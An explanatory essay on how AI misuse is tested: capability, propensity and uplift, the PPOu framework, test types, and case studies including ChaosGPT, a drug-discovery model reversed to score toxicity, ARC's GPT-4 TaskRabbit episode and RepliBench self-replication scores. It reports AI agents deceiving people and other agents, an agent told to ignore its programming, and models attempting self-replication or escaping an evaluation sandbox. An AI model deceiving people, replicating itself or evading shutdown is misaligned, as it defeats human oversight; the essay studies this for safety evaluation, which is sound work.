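# Tracking AI capabilities through deliberate tests of misuse

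## What a misuse test measures

A misuse test is an attempt to get an AI system to do something harmful, or a safe stand-in for it, to learn what the system could do for someone who meant harm. Companies run these tests before they release a model. Government institutes, universities and non-profit groups also run them, as do private individuals, sometimes for an audience. Formal testing concentrates on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The results are easy to misread because similar-looking tests can measure quite different things.

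### The system under test

The subject of a misuse test is usually a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The model learns patterns from a very large body of text, images and other data, and people can use it for many tasks, from summarising a report to writing software. These abilities develop during training, when an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections to improve its output. Because developers do not program the abilities by hand, they have to test the finished model to find out what it can do.

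An agent is a model run in a loop with tools so that it can plan and act over many steps towards a goal. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it memory, tools and repeated prompts. A model may fail a task in a chat window but complete it with a good scaffold, so an agent's score measures the model and the scaffold together.

Safeguards limit what users can get a model to do. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, filters on inputs and outputs, account checks, and monitoring. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, safeguards have become harder to bypass, but users still sometimes succeed.

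Testers often switch off as many of the model's safeguards as they can. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, explains that most tests count a refusal as a failure, even though it doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Attackers with few resources can sometimes defeat refusal training with a cleverly worded prompt or with fine-tuning, which is a short round of extra training. Some developers therefore keep "low-refusal models" just for testing, and may train them further in the skill they are worried about. The case for testing without safeguards is stronger for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because users can remove its safeguards and the developer cannot recall it. Results with the safeguards off overstate what an ordinary customer would get from the public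 product, so measuring that requires a separate run with the safeguards on.

### Four questions and a practice lock

A harmless example helps to keep the questions separate. A beginner has an hour to open a practice lock, the kind hobbyists buy to learn lock-picking, with a set of picks, and can consult an AI model. The figures for the lock below are invented.

A capability is something a system can do when someone tries hard to make it do it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a similar definition from philosophy, in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". For software, "trying" can only mean that someone has set it up to aim at the task. To test a text model on lock-picking, for example, testers must first decide what would count as success, since the model can't physically pick a lock. They might describe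 what a picker feels at a given moment, ask for the next move, and have a locksmith mark the answers. A model that is right 90 times in 100 has the capability, but a score of 10 in 100 is weaker evidence that it lacks the capability, because a better prompt or scaffold might have raised the score. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise says that real tests are not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability.

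Propensity is what a system tends to do without being pushed. For example, an agent running the same model in a simulated office might be told to fetch a document from a locked cabinet. A colleague has the key, and nobody mentions picking the lock. The agent might ask for the key in 97 runs and pick the lock in 3, which the model's marks on a locksmithing test would not have predicted. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that knows how to instruct somebody in making a bioweapon but refrains. Experiments in *PropensityBench* (2025) found that a model's general capability is largely decoupled from its safety propensity, and those in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found predictable differences in task performance between systems with similar capabilities but different tendencies, such as aversion to risk.

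When a human attacker supplies the intention, a model's propensity still matters in one respect, which is its tendency to refuse. Testers who use a low-refusal model deliberately change that tendency to see the model's capability more clearly, so they can't cite the result as evidence of how the released model behaves.

Uplift is the difference a model makes to an attacker's success compared with the tools already available. Measuring it takes people. Suppose that 40 beginners get the lock, the picks, an hour and the internet, and another 40 get all of that plus the model. In the group without the model 20 open the lock; in the group with it, 24 do. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a ratio for such results:

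U = (performance of human with AI) ÷ (performance of human alone)

U is 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2. Even excellent advice from the model may add little if free videos already teach the same thing. Vaccaro and colleagues also want a third condition, in which the AI works alone. This condition is trivial for the lock, but it could matter a good deal for a computer task. If the model does as well alone as it does with a person, the person is only passing on its output.

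The ratio is easy to understand but needs some care. When the measure is a success rate, U has a ceiling. Half of the control group opened the lock, so U could not have exceeded 2 however good the model was. Yet Vaccaro and colleagues give a U of 5 or more as an example of the smallest effect that should concern a safety researcher, and no model can reach that if more than a fifth of people succeed unaided. A rise from 1% to 5% gives a U of 5, while a rise from 40% to 80% gives a U of only 2 but ten times as many extra successes. U becomes infinite when nobody succeeds without the model. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny, but in a small trial it may be luck. If one beginner in twenty could succeed unaided, a control group of 20 would still contain no successes about 36% of the time. A report ought to give both success rates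 beside the ratio.

Uplift also depends on who receives it. A working locksmith would gain nothing from the model, and neither would a child without picks. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes this using a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is the expertise, money, materials and access the actor already has, and a model may add some rungs. Misuse potential, meaning how far a system's capabilities would help a person who wants to cause harm, is a judgment about both the actor's existing resources and what the model adds, so it can be high for a state laboratory and negligible for a novice with the same model.

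AI developers are often vague about which attackers they have in mind. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies. Magic, a small AI company, described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Other policies mentioned only "terrorists" or "low-skilled" attackers, and some didn't describe an attacker. Without a description, it is hard to say how much time, help and equipment a realistic test should allow.

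The last of the four questions, about observed misuse, is whether anyone has actually misused the model. Burglars might ignore it and go on breaking windows, or they might use it for something no tester thought of, such as writing letters to find out which houses are empty. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers are already using general-purpose AI in their cyberattacks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That alone doesn't show how much the AI helps them succeed, so uplift still has to be measured separately.

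### The PPOu framework

In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) call the likelihood of malicious use "fundamentally an epistemic problem" because testers don't fully know what a model can do, and they know even less about the skills and intentions of the people who might abuse it. PPOu stands for Plausibility, Performance and Observed use, which are three stages of inquiry into whether people will use a given system for a given harmful purpose.

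At the plausibility stage, investigators test whether a model can carry out a given misuse even once. If it falls just short and some extra training could close the gap, Goldstein and Sastry would allow a safety margin and still call the misuse plausible. Plausibility is a lower bar than capability, which requires reliable success.

Performance covers how well a system does a task, including the quality and reliability of the result, its cost, how easy it is to get, and the improvement over other methods, called uplift. If a system produces dangerous instructions that a simple web search also finds, it adds little for an attacker. An expensive, unreliable tool that writes malware no better than existing software is unlikely to attract many users.

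Observed use lets experts check their expectations against what people really do, and Goldstein and Sastry break it down into the application, the actor and the frequency. They illustrate the need for this check with US government analysts in the 1980s, who worried that the Soviets would break into American networks if the source code for encryption became public. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide their activities. But people who misuse a system try to keep it secret, so the cases that come to light may differ from those that don't.

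The framework has two gaps that affect how test results should be read. It applies only to harms that someone has already thought of, because investigators must choose a harm before they can test for it. Goldstein and Sastry also focus on people using AI systems and say little about systems acting by themselves, so the framework has no separate stage for propensity. That choice was reasonable in 2024, but the gap looks more serious after July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had left their isolated environment and broken into another company's systems.

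### Kinds of test, from cheap to costly

Written questions are the cheapest kind of test. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a standard way of scoring, so that testers can compare models. LAB-Bench, for biology research, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions. Another benchmark has 322 questions on troubleshooting in virology laboratories, written by virologists with doctorates. Developers can run a batch of mostly automated benchmarks within days. The scores are good for spotting a jump between models and for showing that a new model is weaker than one already judged safe, but they are poor evidence of what a person could accomplish with the answers. Scores can also mislead because a model may have seen the questions during training or may exploit a quirk in them, such as the correct option tending to be the longest.

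Automated tasks test whether a system can do something, not just whether it knows how. An agent may have to repair faulty software, or break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text, an exercise known as "capture the flag". Scoring is still automatic, and testers can repeat a task as often as their resources allow to measure the success rate. But each task covers only part of an attack, and an agent that solves many of them may not be able to combine the steps. The tasks also leave out the external obstacles a real attacker would face.

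In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and probe the system by hand. They can follow up a surprising answer, which no fixed test can do, and they are well suited to the plausibility stage. Their findings depend heavily on who they are and how much time they have. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that the exercise typically ends once harmful content appears, so nobody learns whether a user could have acted on it. They also complain that red-team reports rarely include a comparison with ordinary tools such as web search.

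Simulated environments reproduce a longer stretch of an attack. In cybersecurity, this is usually done with a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising or testing attacks, which an agent has to get through from one end to the other. Success there is much stronger evidence than a score on isolated puzzles, because it doesn't depend on guessing which single skill is the bottleneck. The simulation still has to be safe and legal, and CSIS points out that no safe test can perfectly reproduce a classified network or a real crisis.

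Trials with human participants are the most direct way to measure uplift, but they cost the most and can take months to plan, run and analyse. Later trials in biology have also produced some awkward results. A trial can overstate the danger because the organisers give participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find alone. A small trial can also miss a real effect, which Vaccaro and colleagues consider the worse mistake. They recommend samples large enough to give a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern.

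Participants usually work on a safe proxy for the dangerous task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest extending findings from a proxy to the dangerous task only if the proxy predicts performance on similar tasks with an R² above 0.25 on fresh data. An R² of 0.25 still leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained, which is a large share when the task involves a weapon.

Some trials study the target of the misuse instead of the attacker, though few harms can be tested on the public this way. In one that Goldstein and Sastry describe, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model, to see whether a bad actor could fake the views of constituents. The legislators answered the model's letters only slightly less often than those written by people.

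Human trials are too expensive to run for every new model, so Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from cheap benchmark scores, using a regression fitted to past trials. They would save new trials for spot checks and worrying forecasts. The idea is sensible, but the regression needs comparable trials, and their own review found that existing trials were small and inconsistent, and often lacked a proper control group.

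### Who runs the tests

Developers do much of the testing themselves. Their staff know the models best and can alter the safeguards, but may lack expertise in a particular threat. Goldstein and Sastry also warn that employees who think their company wants to ship a product have a reason to play down what they find. The Frontier Model Forum reports that most frontier developers keep the assessment team separate from the team that builds the model, which helps, although both teams still answer to the same company.

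Outside specialists bring a wider range of knowledge, and some independent evaluators, such as the research non-profit METR, mainly do testing. They usually depend on the developer for access and often sign non-disclosure agreements that may discourage them from speaking up. Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, can run their own tests or oversee those run by others. Goldstein and Sastry see a practical advantage in a central overseer because it could vet a researcher once for work at several companies and set common rules for handling dangerous findings.

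Hobbyists have none of this access. They work with public products or open-weight models, choose their own goals and publish what they like. They usually produce demonstrations, single runs that show something can happen but don't measure how often. One example is ChaosGPT, a public stunt in 2023 that gave an agent openly destructive goals.

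## Public experiments that told an AI to do harm

In April 2023 an anonymous programmer gave an AI agent called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity and posted a video of the attempt on YouTube. The agent searched the web and posted some tweets, but harmed no one. Two other groups had already run similar experiments more carefully. A drug-discovery company had reversed a safety objective in its own software, and a research group had tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could gather money and copy itself. Some of these experiments support much stronger conclusions than others.

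### ChaosGPT

ChaosGPT was a modified copy of Auto-GPT, an open-source scaffold that Toran Bruce Richards released on 30 March 2023. Auto-GPT writes its own follow-up prompts instead of waiting for the user to write them, as a chatbot does, so the user only has to state an overall goal. The forum post *Auto-GPT open-sourced disaster* quotes the Auto-GPT developers' description of a program that would build and manage businesses "to increase net worth".

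A run starts when the user gives the agent a name, a character and a list of goals. The program sends these to a language model, which replies in a fixed format with a thought, the reasoning behind it, a plan, a criticism of the plan, and a command for one of the available tools. The program carries out the command, adds the result to the next prompt and asks the model for another step. The program can also save notes to files, because the model has no memory between requests.

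According to the instructions for *Auto-GPT*, the program normally stopped after each step so that the user could approve one command, approve a fixed number in advance, give feedback or quit. Continuous mode removed this stop. The developers advised against using it, warning that the program might run forever or do things the user would not have authorised.

ChaosGPT's programmer switched on continuous mode. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reported that the programmer also gave the agent the character of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". Its five goals were to destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation, and attain immortality. Its tools let it browse the internet, read and write files, communicate with other GPT agents, and run code.

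The first video, about 25 minutes long, went up on 5 April. Futurism transcribed the opening step. The model's first "thought" was to find the most destructive weapons available to humans. It planned to search for them on Google, write an article about the results and work the weapons into its long-term strategy. Under "criticism" it wrote that it would need help from other GPT agents. The search turned up a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1961. None of the agent's tools could help it obtain one. The model then proposed tweeting about the bomb to attract followers interested in destructive weapons.

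Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) describes how ChaosGPT next tried to recruit help by starting a second agent, running on the older model GPT-3.5, to do more research on weapons. The second agent answered that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT then planned to deceive it and told it to ignore its programming. When this failed, ChaosGPT went back to searching Google by itself. Refusal training presumably explains the second agent's answer, but ChaosGPT's main model, also from OpenAI, had accepted a much more harmful goal.

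At that point, the agent's only effect on the outside world was two tweets. One was about the Tsar Bomba. The other described human beings as "among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence" and included a promise to eliminate them. The account had 19 followers when Vice checked.

A second video followed within days. According to Vice's *AI Tasked With ‘Destroying Humanity’ Now ‘Working on Control Over Humanity’*, the model ranked its goals by how achievable they were and chose manipulation. It planned to answer comments on its tweets, research manipulation techniques and win people over while concealing its intentions. It then tweeted that the masses are easily swayed, told one user that humanity was doomed and promised another a reward under its rule.

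By then the account had around 2,600 followers, and IFLScience's *An AI Program Is Currently Trying To Destroy Humanity* later put the number at over 7,000. That growth is the only figure that looks like progress towards a goal, but it is hard to credit to the agent. Know Your Meme, which documents internet fads, records that press coverage began on 7 April and that the first video drew more than 119,000 views in a week, so people were probably following a funny news story. Finding out how much the agent's writing contributed would have required running a similar account without an AI and giving it the same publicity.

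Published accounts disagree about which model ran ChaosGPT's main loop. The Decoder says it was GPT-3.5. Futurism describes the underlying project, Auto-GPT, as an attempt to make GPT-4 autonomous, and Auto-GPT's developers said that GPT-4 drove their program. But Auto-GPT's instructions also include an option to use GPT-3.5 alone, so either model was possible. The video's description, as Know Your Meme reports it, mentions only OpenAI's official API, which lets other programs use the company's models. ChaosGPT did start a GPT-3.5 agent, but it could have done so while running on either model. This uncertainty makes it harder to compare ChaosGPT with newer agents, because GPT-4 was much stronger than GPT-3.5.

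### A drug-discovery program in reverse

The drug-discovery experiment began when Spiez Laboratory asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses AI to look for new medicines, to give a conference talk on how somebody could misuse that technology. Spiez, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, holds the conference every two years for scientists and disarmament experts to discuss how new science might affect the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. The company's researchers later admitted that they had never considered such misuse before the invitation.

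Their software proposes new molecules and uses other models to predict what each one would do in the body. Normally it rewards predicted activity against a disease and penalises predicted toxicity. For the conference, the researchers made it reward toxicity as well. In less than six hours on one of the company's own servers, it generated 40,000 molecules that scored within the range the team had set. They included known chemical warfare agents and new molecules predicted to be more toxic than the known agents. Ekins, the company's chief executive, published this account with Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022, and reproduces it in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*.

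The researchers worked only on a computer and made none of the molecules, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). They withheld the details of their method from the published paper, although the journal's reviewers could see them. Spiez Laboratory checked the text before the researchers submitted it, and Ekins recalls that the editor and reviewers then cut more details from the already censored version. The paper took five months to publish.

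This experiment was much more serious than ChaosGPT because specialists ran a working tool on a task close to its ordinary use, and each output had a score. However, all 40,000 molecules came from one run, so they count as a single trial. The scores are a model's predictions, and nobody knows how many of the new molecules would be as toxic as predicted, or whether a chemist could make them.

It is also unclear how much such a list would help an attacker. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022), a reply published within weeks, called the idea of AI inventing chemical warfare agents an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already has enough of them. The objection is fair, because an attacker who wants a known agent doesn't need software to rediscover it, and the experiment did not test whether the list would make any other part of an attack easier. The experiment did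 show that a company with no interest in weapons could turn its software towards them in an afternoon, which the company had not realised.

### What one run can prove

A single demonstration is sometimes enough evidence. For example, one recorded plan towards a violent goal refutes the claim that a model will never make such a plan.

A single run is very weak evidence of how often something would happen. An agent with a true success rate of only 5% will still succeed on its first attempt one time in twenty, so one success can't rule out a rate that low by the usual 95% standard. Likewise, one failure can't rule out a success rate of 95%. ChaosGPT was certain to fail with the tools it had, but the video alone couldn't have shown that agents of 2023 were incapable of, say, recruiting another agent.

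Selective reporting makes this worse. An agent that succeeds in 10% of runs has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty runs, and its owner may post only the best run. Viewers usually can't tell how many attempts came before it.

Repeating a test reduces the effect of chance, and publishing every run prevents selective reporting. A measurement also needs a baseline, such as a person doing the task without the agent, or an older agent doing the same task. Testers have to keep the conditions fixed, which means recording the exact model, scaffold, tools, budget and amount of human help, and they have to write the scoring rule before they see the results. ChaosGPT met none of these requirements. Its goals gave no way to score partial progress, since an agent that got halfway to destroying humanity and one that got nowhere would both count as failures.

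### GPT-4 and the hired worker

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became METR. ARC tested whether the model could replicate autonomously, meaning it could set up copies of itself and acquire the resources to keep them running without a person's help.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how ARC put the model in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program, given a rented cloud server, a modest budget and access to a language model, could earn money, copy itself and become harder to shut down. The tasks included making sensible plans, setting up an open-source language model on a new server, phishing a particular person (tricking them with a deceptive message), and hiring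 people online for small jobs. ARC found the model "ineffective" at replicating itself.

OpenAI and ARC both treated this as preliminary. ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version, which was better at solving problems and could work with longer texts. The report says ARC would need to fine-tune the model and test the final version before anyone could reliably judge the released product.

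Despite that negative verdict, the test drew attention for an episode in which the model appeared to succeed. According to the report, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to tell people from programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was, and replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker then supplied the answer.

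The full transcript, which ARC Evals later published as *The TaskRabbit example*, shows that the researchers had arranged much of this. The opening prompt told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a human to open an account for it at a paid CAPTCHA-solving service. The prompt also gave it a TaskRabbit account, an email address, a phone number, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, also records that the researchers provided the credentials and suggested hiring a worker.

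The model had no working web browser either. A researcher typed and clicked on its behalf, described each page to it in text, and was "fairly forgiving" when its commands were ambiguous. The model wrote the job advertisement, offered $20, picked a worker and got the account. When it tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA and proposed delegating the puzzle to a copy of itself, which would have been no more able to solve it. The researcher deleted that reasoning and added a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The model went back to the worker, who solved that puzzle. The website then presented a second puzzle, and when the model returned to the chat for more help, the worker asked whether it was a robot.

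The model came up with the false answer itself. The published transcript contains no instruction to lie at that point, although the prompt had already made deception part of the task by including a false name. The worker solved the second puzzle too, and the model left a five-star review and a 10% tip. The CAPTCHA had expired by the time the model submitted the solution, perhaps because relying on a person to operate the browser was so slow. The researcher then ended the run, and the model never got into the account.

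The episode shows that a language model could invent a plausible lie when a question threatened its task, and that a person might accept it. It doesn't show that GPT-4 could have found, hired and managed that person alone. ARC Evals had a reasonable motive for helping, because its researchers were looking for abilities just beyond the model's reach and would have learned nothing about the harder steps if the agent had got stuck on something trivial. But once a person has repaired a run where it was failing, nobody can tell how much of the result was due to the model.

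For its next report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), ARC Evals stopped rescuing agents that got stuck and stepped in only to get past refusals. The report also defined the ability to replicate and adapt more carefully. A system with this ability must be able, among other things, to turn money or other resources into more computing power, but it does not have to steal its own parameters or escape from its developer, because an attacker might already have the parameters and give them to the system.

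The report's 12 tasks ranged from looking something up on Wikipedia to running a phishing campaign. The summary *ARC Evals new report* says the released version of GPT-4 completed three more tasks than the early version. The March test therefore probably understated the abilities of the model OpenAI was about to release. Fixed tasks also let outsiders check the work. For *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents*, a programmer built a similar agent on GPT-4 and ran it through the same tasks on a laptop, but didn't copy every detail of the original set-up.

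OpenAI later ran a scored test of its own. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, succeeded in none of 100 trials on replication tasks, though it completed some of the smaller steps. This result is much more informative than ChaosGPT's failure. If the trials were independent and equally difficult, a true success rate above about 3% would have had at least a 95% chance of producing a success. That limit applies only to the tasks and scaffold tested, and a better scaffold might have raised the rate. The success rate also leaves out progress on the smaller steps, because a model that finishes four steps out of five scores zero, as does one that finishes none.

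### Self-replication, one step at a time

Testing each part of the job separately makes that progress visible. The UK AI Security Institute does this with RepliBench, a set of 20 tests of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. The tests cover obtaining a model's parameters and computing power, installing a copy, and keeping it running. In one test an agent has to buy time on a cloud computer, and in another it has to pass financial services' identity checks.

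The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* follows 11 of the 20 tests over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two frontier models had passed 60%. The Institute normally gives each model ten attempts at every task, so luck is unlikely to explain such a large increase. Successive models also face the same tasks and get a score on each, unlike in the ChaosGPT experiment.

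The 60% is an average over separate, simplified tasks, not the chance that a model would succeed in copying itself. A real attempt would have to get through all the stages in a row without anybody noticing. If there were four independent stages and an agent had a 60% chance at each, it would complete the whole sequence about 13% of the time. That figure is only illustrative, because the models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install a copy and keep it running. In 2025 the Institute judged that models were unlikely to complete the whole process in real conditions.

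The tests also don't measure whether a model would try to replicate on its own. The Institute describes self-replication as a model copying itself without anyone explicitly prompting it to, but the agent in the tests is told what to achieve, so the series measures only capability. The Institute wrote in the same report that there was not yet evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. This gap matters less for deliberate misuse, because the person running the agent supplies the goal, as ChaosGPT's programmer did.

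The rise may not be due to the models alone, because scaffolds improved over the same period. On a separate software engineering test, the Institute found that the best scaffolds helped most in late 2024, when they raised the average success rate by almost 40% over a basic set-up. The cause may hardly matter for assessing danger, since an attacker can use the newest model with the newest scaffold. It matters more for forecasting, because changing the scaffold can raise the score of a model that is already on sale.

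### Turning ChaosGPT into a measurement

Someone could repeat ChaosGPT with a current agent in an afternoon, and the video would probably be more impressive, but it would still be a demonstration. A proper rerun would first replace the goal, because every agent would score zero on "destroy humanity". Testers would need harmless stand-ins for the things ChaosGPT attempted, such as finding specified information, recruiting a second agent that has instructions to refuse, and gaining followers, and would score each by a written rule.

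The whole test would have to run in a closed simulation. ChaosGPT ran on the live internet, where news coverage altered its results and a more capable agent could do real damage. On a simulated social network with artificial users, every agent could start with no followers and no publicity. The simulation would be less realistic, however, since artificial users may be much easier or harder to persuade than people.

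The number of runs testers need depends on how large a difference they want to detect. To have an 80% chance of telling an agent that succeeds 10% of the time from one that succeeds 20% of the time, they would need about 200 runs of each. Ten runs would be enough to notice a jump from 5% to 60%, but testers would usually miss a smaller change between one model and the next.

Many of those runs would be comparisons. Testers could give the same agent a harmless goal of similar difficulty, such as recruiting help for a charity appeal, to see whether the violent wording changed its performance. They could run the old model in the new scaffold and the new model in the old one, to separate the model's contribution to any improvement from the scaffold's. A person with an ordinary web browser could attempt the same tasks, to show whether the agent added anything. Each test would also need separate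 runs with the safeguards on and off, because the agent that ChaosGPT tried to recruit refused and the main model didn't.

The original 2023 run could not serve as the first point in such a series because nobody can recreate it exactly. Auto-GPT's code is public and the goals are on record, but it is unclear whether the run used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Testers would have to run both models, if they could still get the versions from that time, and treat the results as a new baseline.

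### What people made of ChaosGPT

Some people who watched the ChaosGPT video in 2023 thought the agent's incompetence was temporary, and worried less about the agent itself than about how easily it would improve. It ran on Auto-GPT, which is ordinary software wrapped around a model that someone else supplies. When a better model appears, the user can improve the agent by changing a setting.

The later tests support the general direction of that argument. RepliBench scores rose more than twelvefold in about two years, and a hobbyist could have used many of the same models. The tests don't support the stronger claim that every new model brings an agent visibly closer to its goal. GPT-4o came out more than a year after GPT-4 and still scored zero on OpenAI's replication tasks. Models can improve at parts of a job for a long time before anyone sees one complete the whole job, and that success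 might then come quite suddenly.

Sceptics thought the video was mostly theatre. Vice's second article concluded that there was little to fear, because the agent could search and tweet but had no way to get weapons, and because its threats echoed science fiction and internet forums. Auto-GPT's format adds to the drama by labelling the model's output as "thoughts" and "reasoning" whatever the task. The talk of chaos and domination came from the programmer's own list of goals. Dharna and colleagues likewise left most "highly staged and/or scaffolded demonstrations" out of their collection and concentrated on behaviour that surprised people studying something else.

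This judgment is right about ChaosGPT, but it would be a mistake to extend it to agents in general, because a theatrical demonstration is weak evidence of either danger or safety. We can learn almost nothing from a silly 2023 video about what an agent could do in 2025, and the RepliBench results show that the skills involved had changed a great deal by then.

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, agreed in its *AI Safety Newsletter #2* that ChaosGPT had neither the intelligence nor the means to do serious harm. But the group worried that if somebody one day builds an AI system that can, "it only takes one person to ask it to cause that harm". The newsletter calls this the unilateralist's curse. The term usually describes a group of well-meaning people who could each take a risky step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Even if most of them correctly judge the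 step unwise, the one who misjudges it most badly will go ahead, so the larger the group, the more likely it is that somebody acts. The newsletter applies the same logic to people who mean harm.

The arithmetic is simple. If N people have access to a system and each has a small, independent probability p of asking it to do something terrible, the probability that at least one of them asks is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

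If each of a million users has a one-in-a-million chance of asking an AI to do harm, the probability that at least one of them asks is about 63%. With ten million users, it is above 99.99%. Making people slightly less inclined to ask does little good at that scale, so protection has to come mainly from restricting access or making the request fail.

ChaosGPT is decent evidence for the first half of this argument. Auto-GPT had been public for six days when somebody used it to ask for the end of humanity. But the formula covers only the number of requests, and the harm also depends on how likely each request is to succeed. ChaosGPT had no chance of succeeding. The number of requests and their chance of success may also be connected. Many people might ask a harmless program to destroy the world as a joke, and the programmer may have felt free to do so because the request was certain to fail.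 Presumably fewer people would make the same request of a system they believed could carry it out.

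## The argument for tracking before the danger is there

After ChaosGPT, we can assume that somebody will ask every new agent to do harm. What changes over time is the chance that such a request succeeds. The argument for tracking is that testers can watch this chance rise while it is still low, which gives other people time to prepare. It has four premises:

1. Dangerous capabilities grow out of weaker ones that tests can detect.
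2. Tests detect them early enough for people to prepare.
3. Somebody with the power to act on the results does so.
4. The gain is greater than the cost of testing, including any harm the tests do.

The benefit shrinks quickly if each premise is only partly true. Suppose tests give timely warning of half of all dangers, somebody acts on half of those warnings, and each action prevents half of the harm. Testing would then prevent one eighth of the total harm. That could still be well worth doing if the harm is a pandemic, but it is much less than people might expect from a graph of steadily rising test scores.

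### Finding problems while they are small

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, gave an influential early version of the argument. A developer can train a model with dangerous skills without meaning to, so the paper proposes testing weaker models before a large training run. The developer would test earlier models and small experimental ones, and use the results to try to forecast how the planned model will perform. It would then repeat the tests at regular intervals during the run. If the results were worrying, it could investigate the cause, change the training method or train a smaller model instead.

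For early tracking to work, the tests need to include tasks of very different difficulty. If only a dangerous model can pass a test, scores stay at zero until the danger has arrived, and scores can't rise any further on a test that every model already passes.

In *On AutoGPT* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, made a more practical argument for facing the problem early. He thought the agents of the time had accomplished almost nothing, yet he was glad people were building them. He would have preferred AI models to remain tools that only answer questions, but people had already shown that they would turn any model into an agent if they could. If nobody had tried this with GPT-4, models would have kept improving until somebody built an agent on a much stronger one, with no experience of how agents go wrong. Mowshowitz called this an "agent overhang". If people build weak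 agents first, the early failures should be small and leave time to correct mistakes. He therefore wanted experiments to establish how much damage agents could do "at every step".

The argument is persuasive about failures, because people can learn from an agent that wastes its owner's money or gets stuck in a loop, with little harm done. But Mowshowitz assumed that people would build agents anyway. Public tinkering also makes agents better, so it may bring both the knowledge and the danger sooner. Closed tests avoid much of this problem, because testers can find out what a model does in a good scaffold without publishing the scaffold. Small failures can also be falsely reassuring, as with ChaosGPT.

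Shevlane and colleagues describe a related problem called capability overhang, in which a model has an ability that nobody has noticed. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did much better on some tasks when prompted to reason step by step. Testers therefore need to go back to old models when a new technique appears, because earlier reassuring results may no longer hold.

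Sarah Constantin, a writer whose objections Mowshowitz discusses, doubted that weak agents could reveal much about dangerous ones. She thought a dangerous agent would need to understand cause and effect and have goals that stay stable as its picture of the world changes. Agents like Auto-GPT had neither, and she didn't expect agents with both in the 2020s. If she is right, dangerous agents will require something new, beyond the abilities testers can measure now. Mowshowitz replied that better models and years of tinkering would probably supply what was missing. Constantin's objection has less force against tests of misuse, because a human attacker can supply the goal and correct the agent when it goes off course.

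### Sudden abilities

If dangerous abilities appear without warning, tests of weaker models can't reveal them in advance. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. It concludes that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance.

Adding three-digit numbers is a well-known example. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Someone who had tested only the two smaller models would hardly have expected the third result. But the largest model was more than thirteen times the size of the next largest, and even steady progress looks abrupt across a gap that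 wide.

The scoring can also make progress look sudden. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, a model has the same chance p of succeeding at each, and one mistake ruins the attempt. If the result of one step doesn't affect the others, the chance of completing the attack is p^32.

| Success per step | Whole task completed | Average steps completed before the first mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.08% | 4.0 |
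| 0.90 | 3% | 8.7 |
| 0.95 | 19% | 15.3 |
| 0.98 | 52% | 23.3 |

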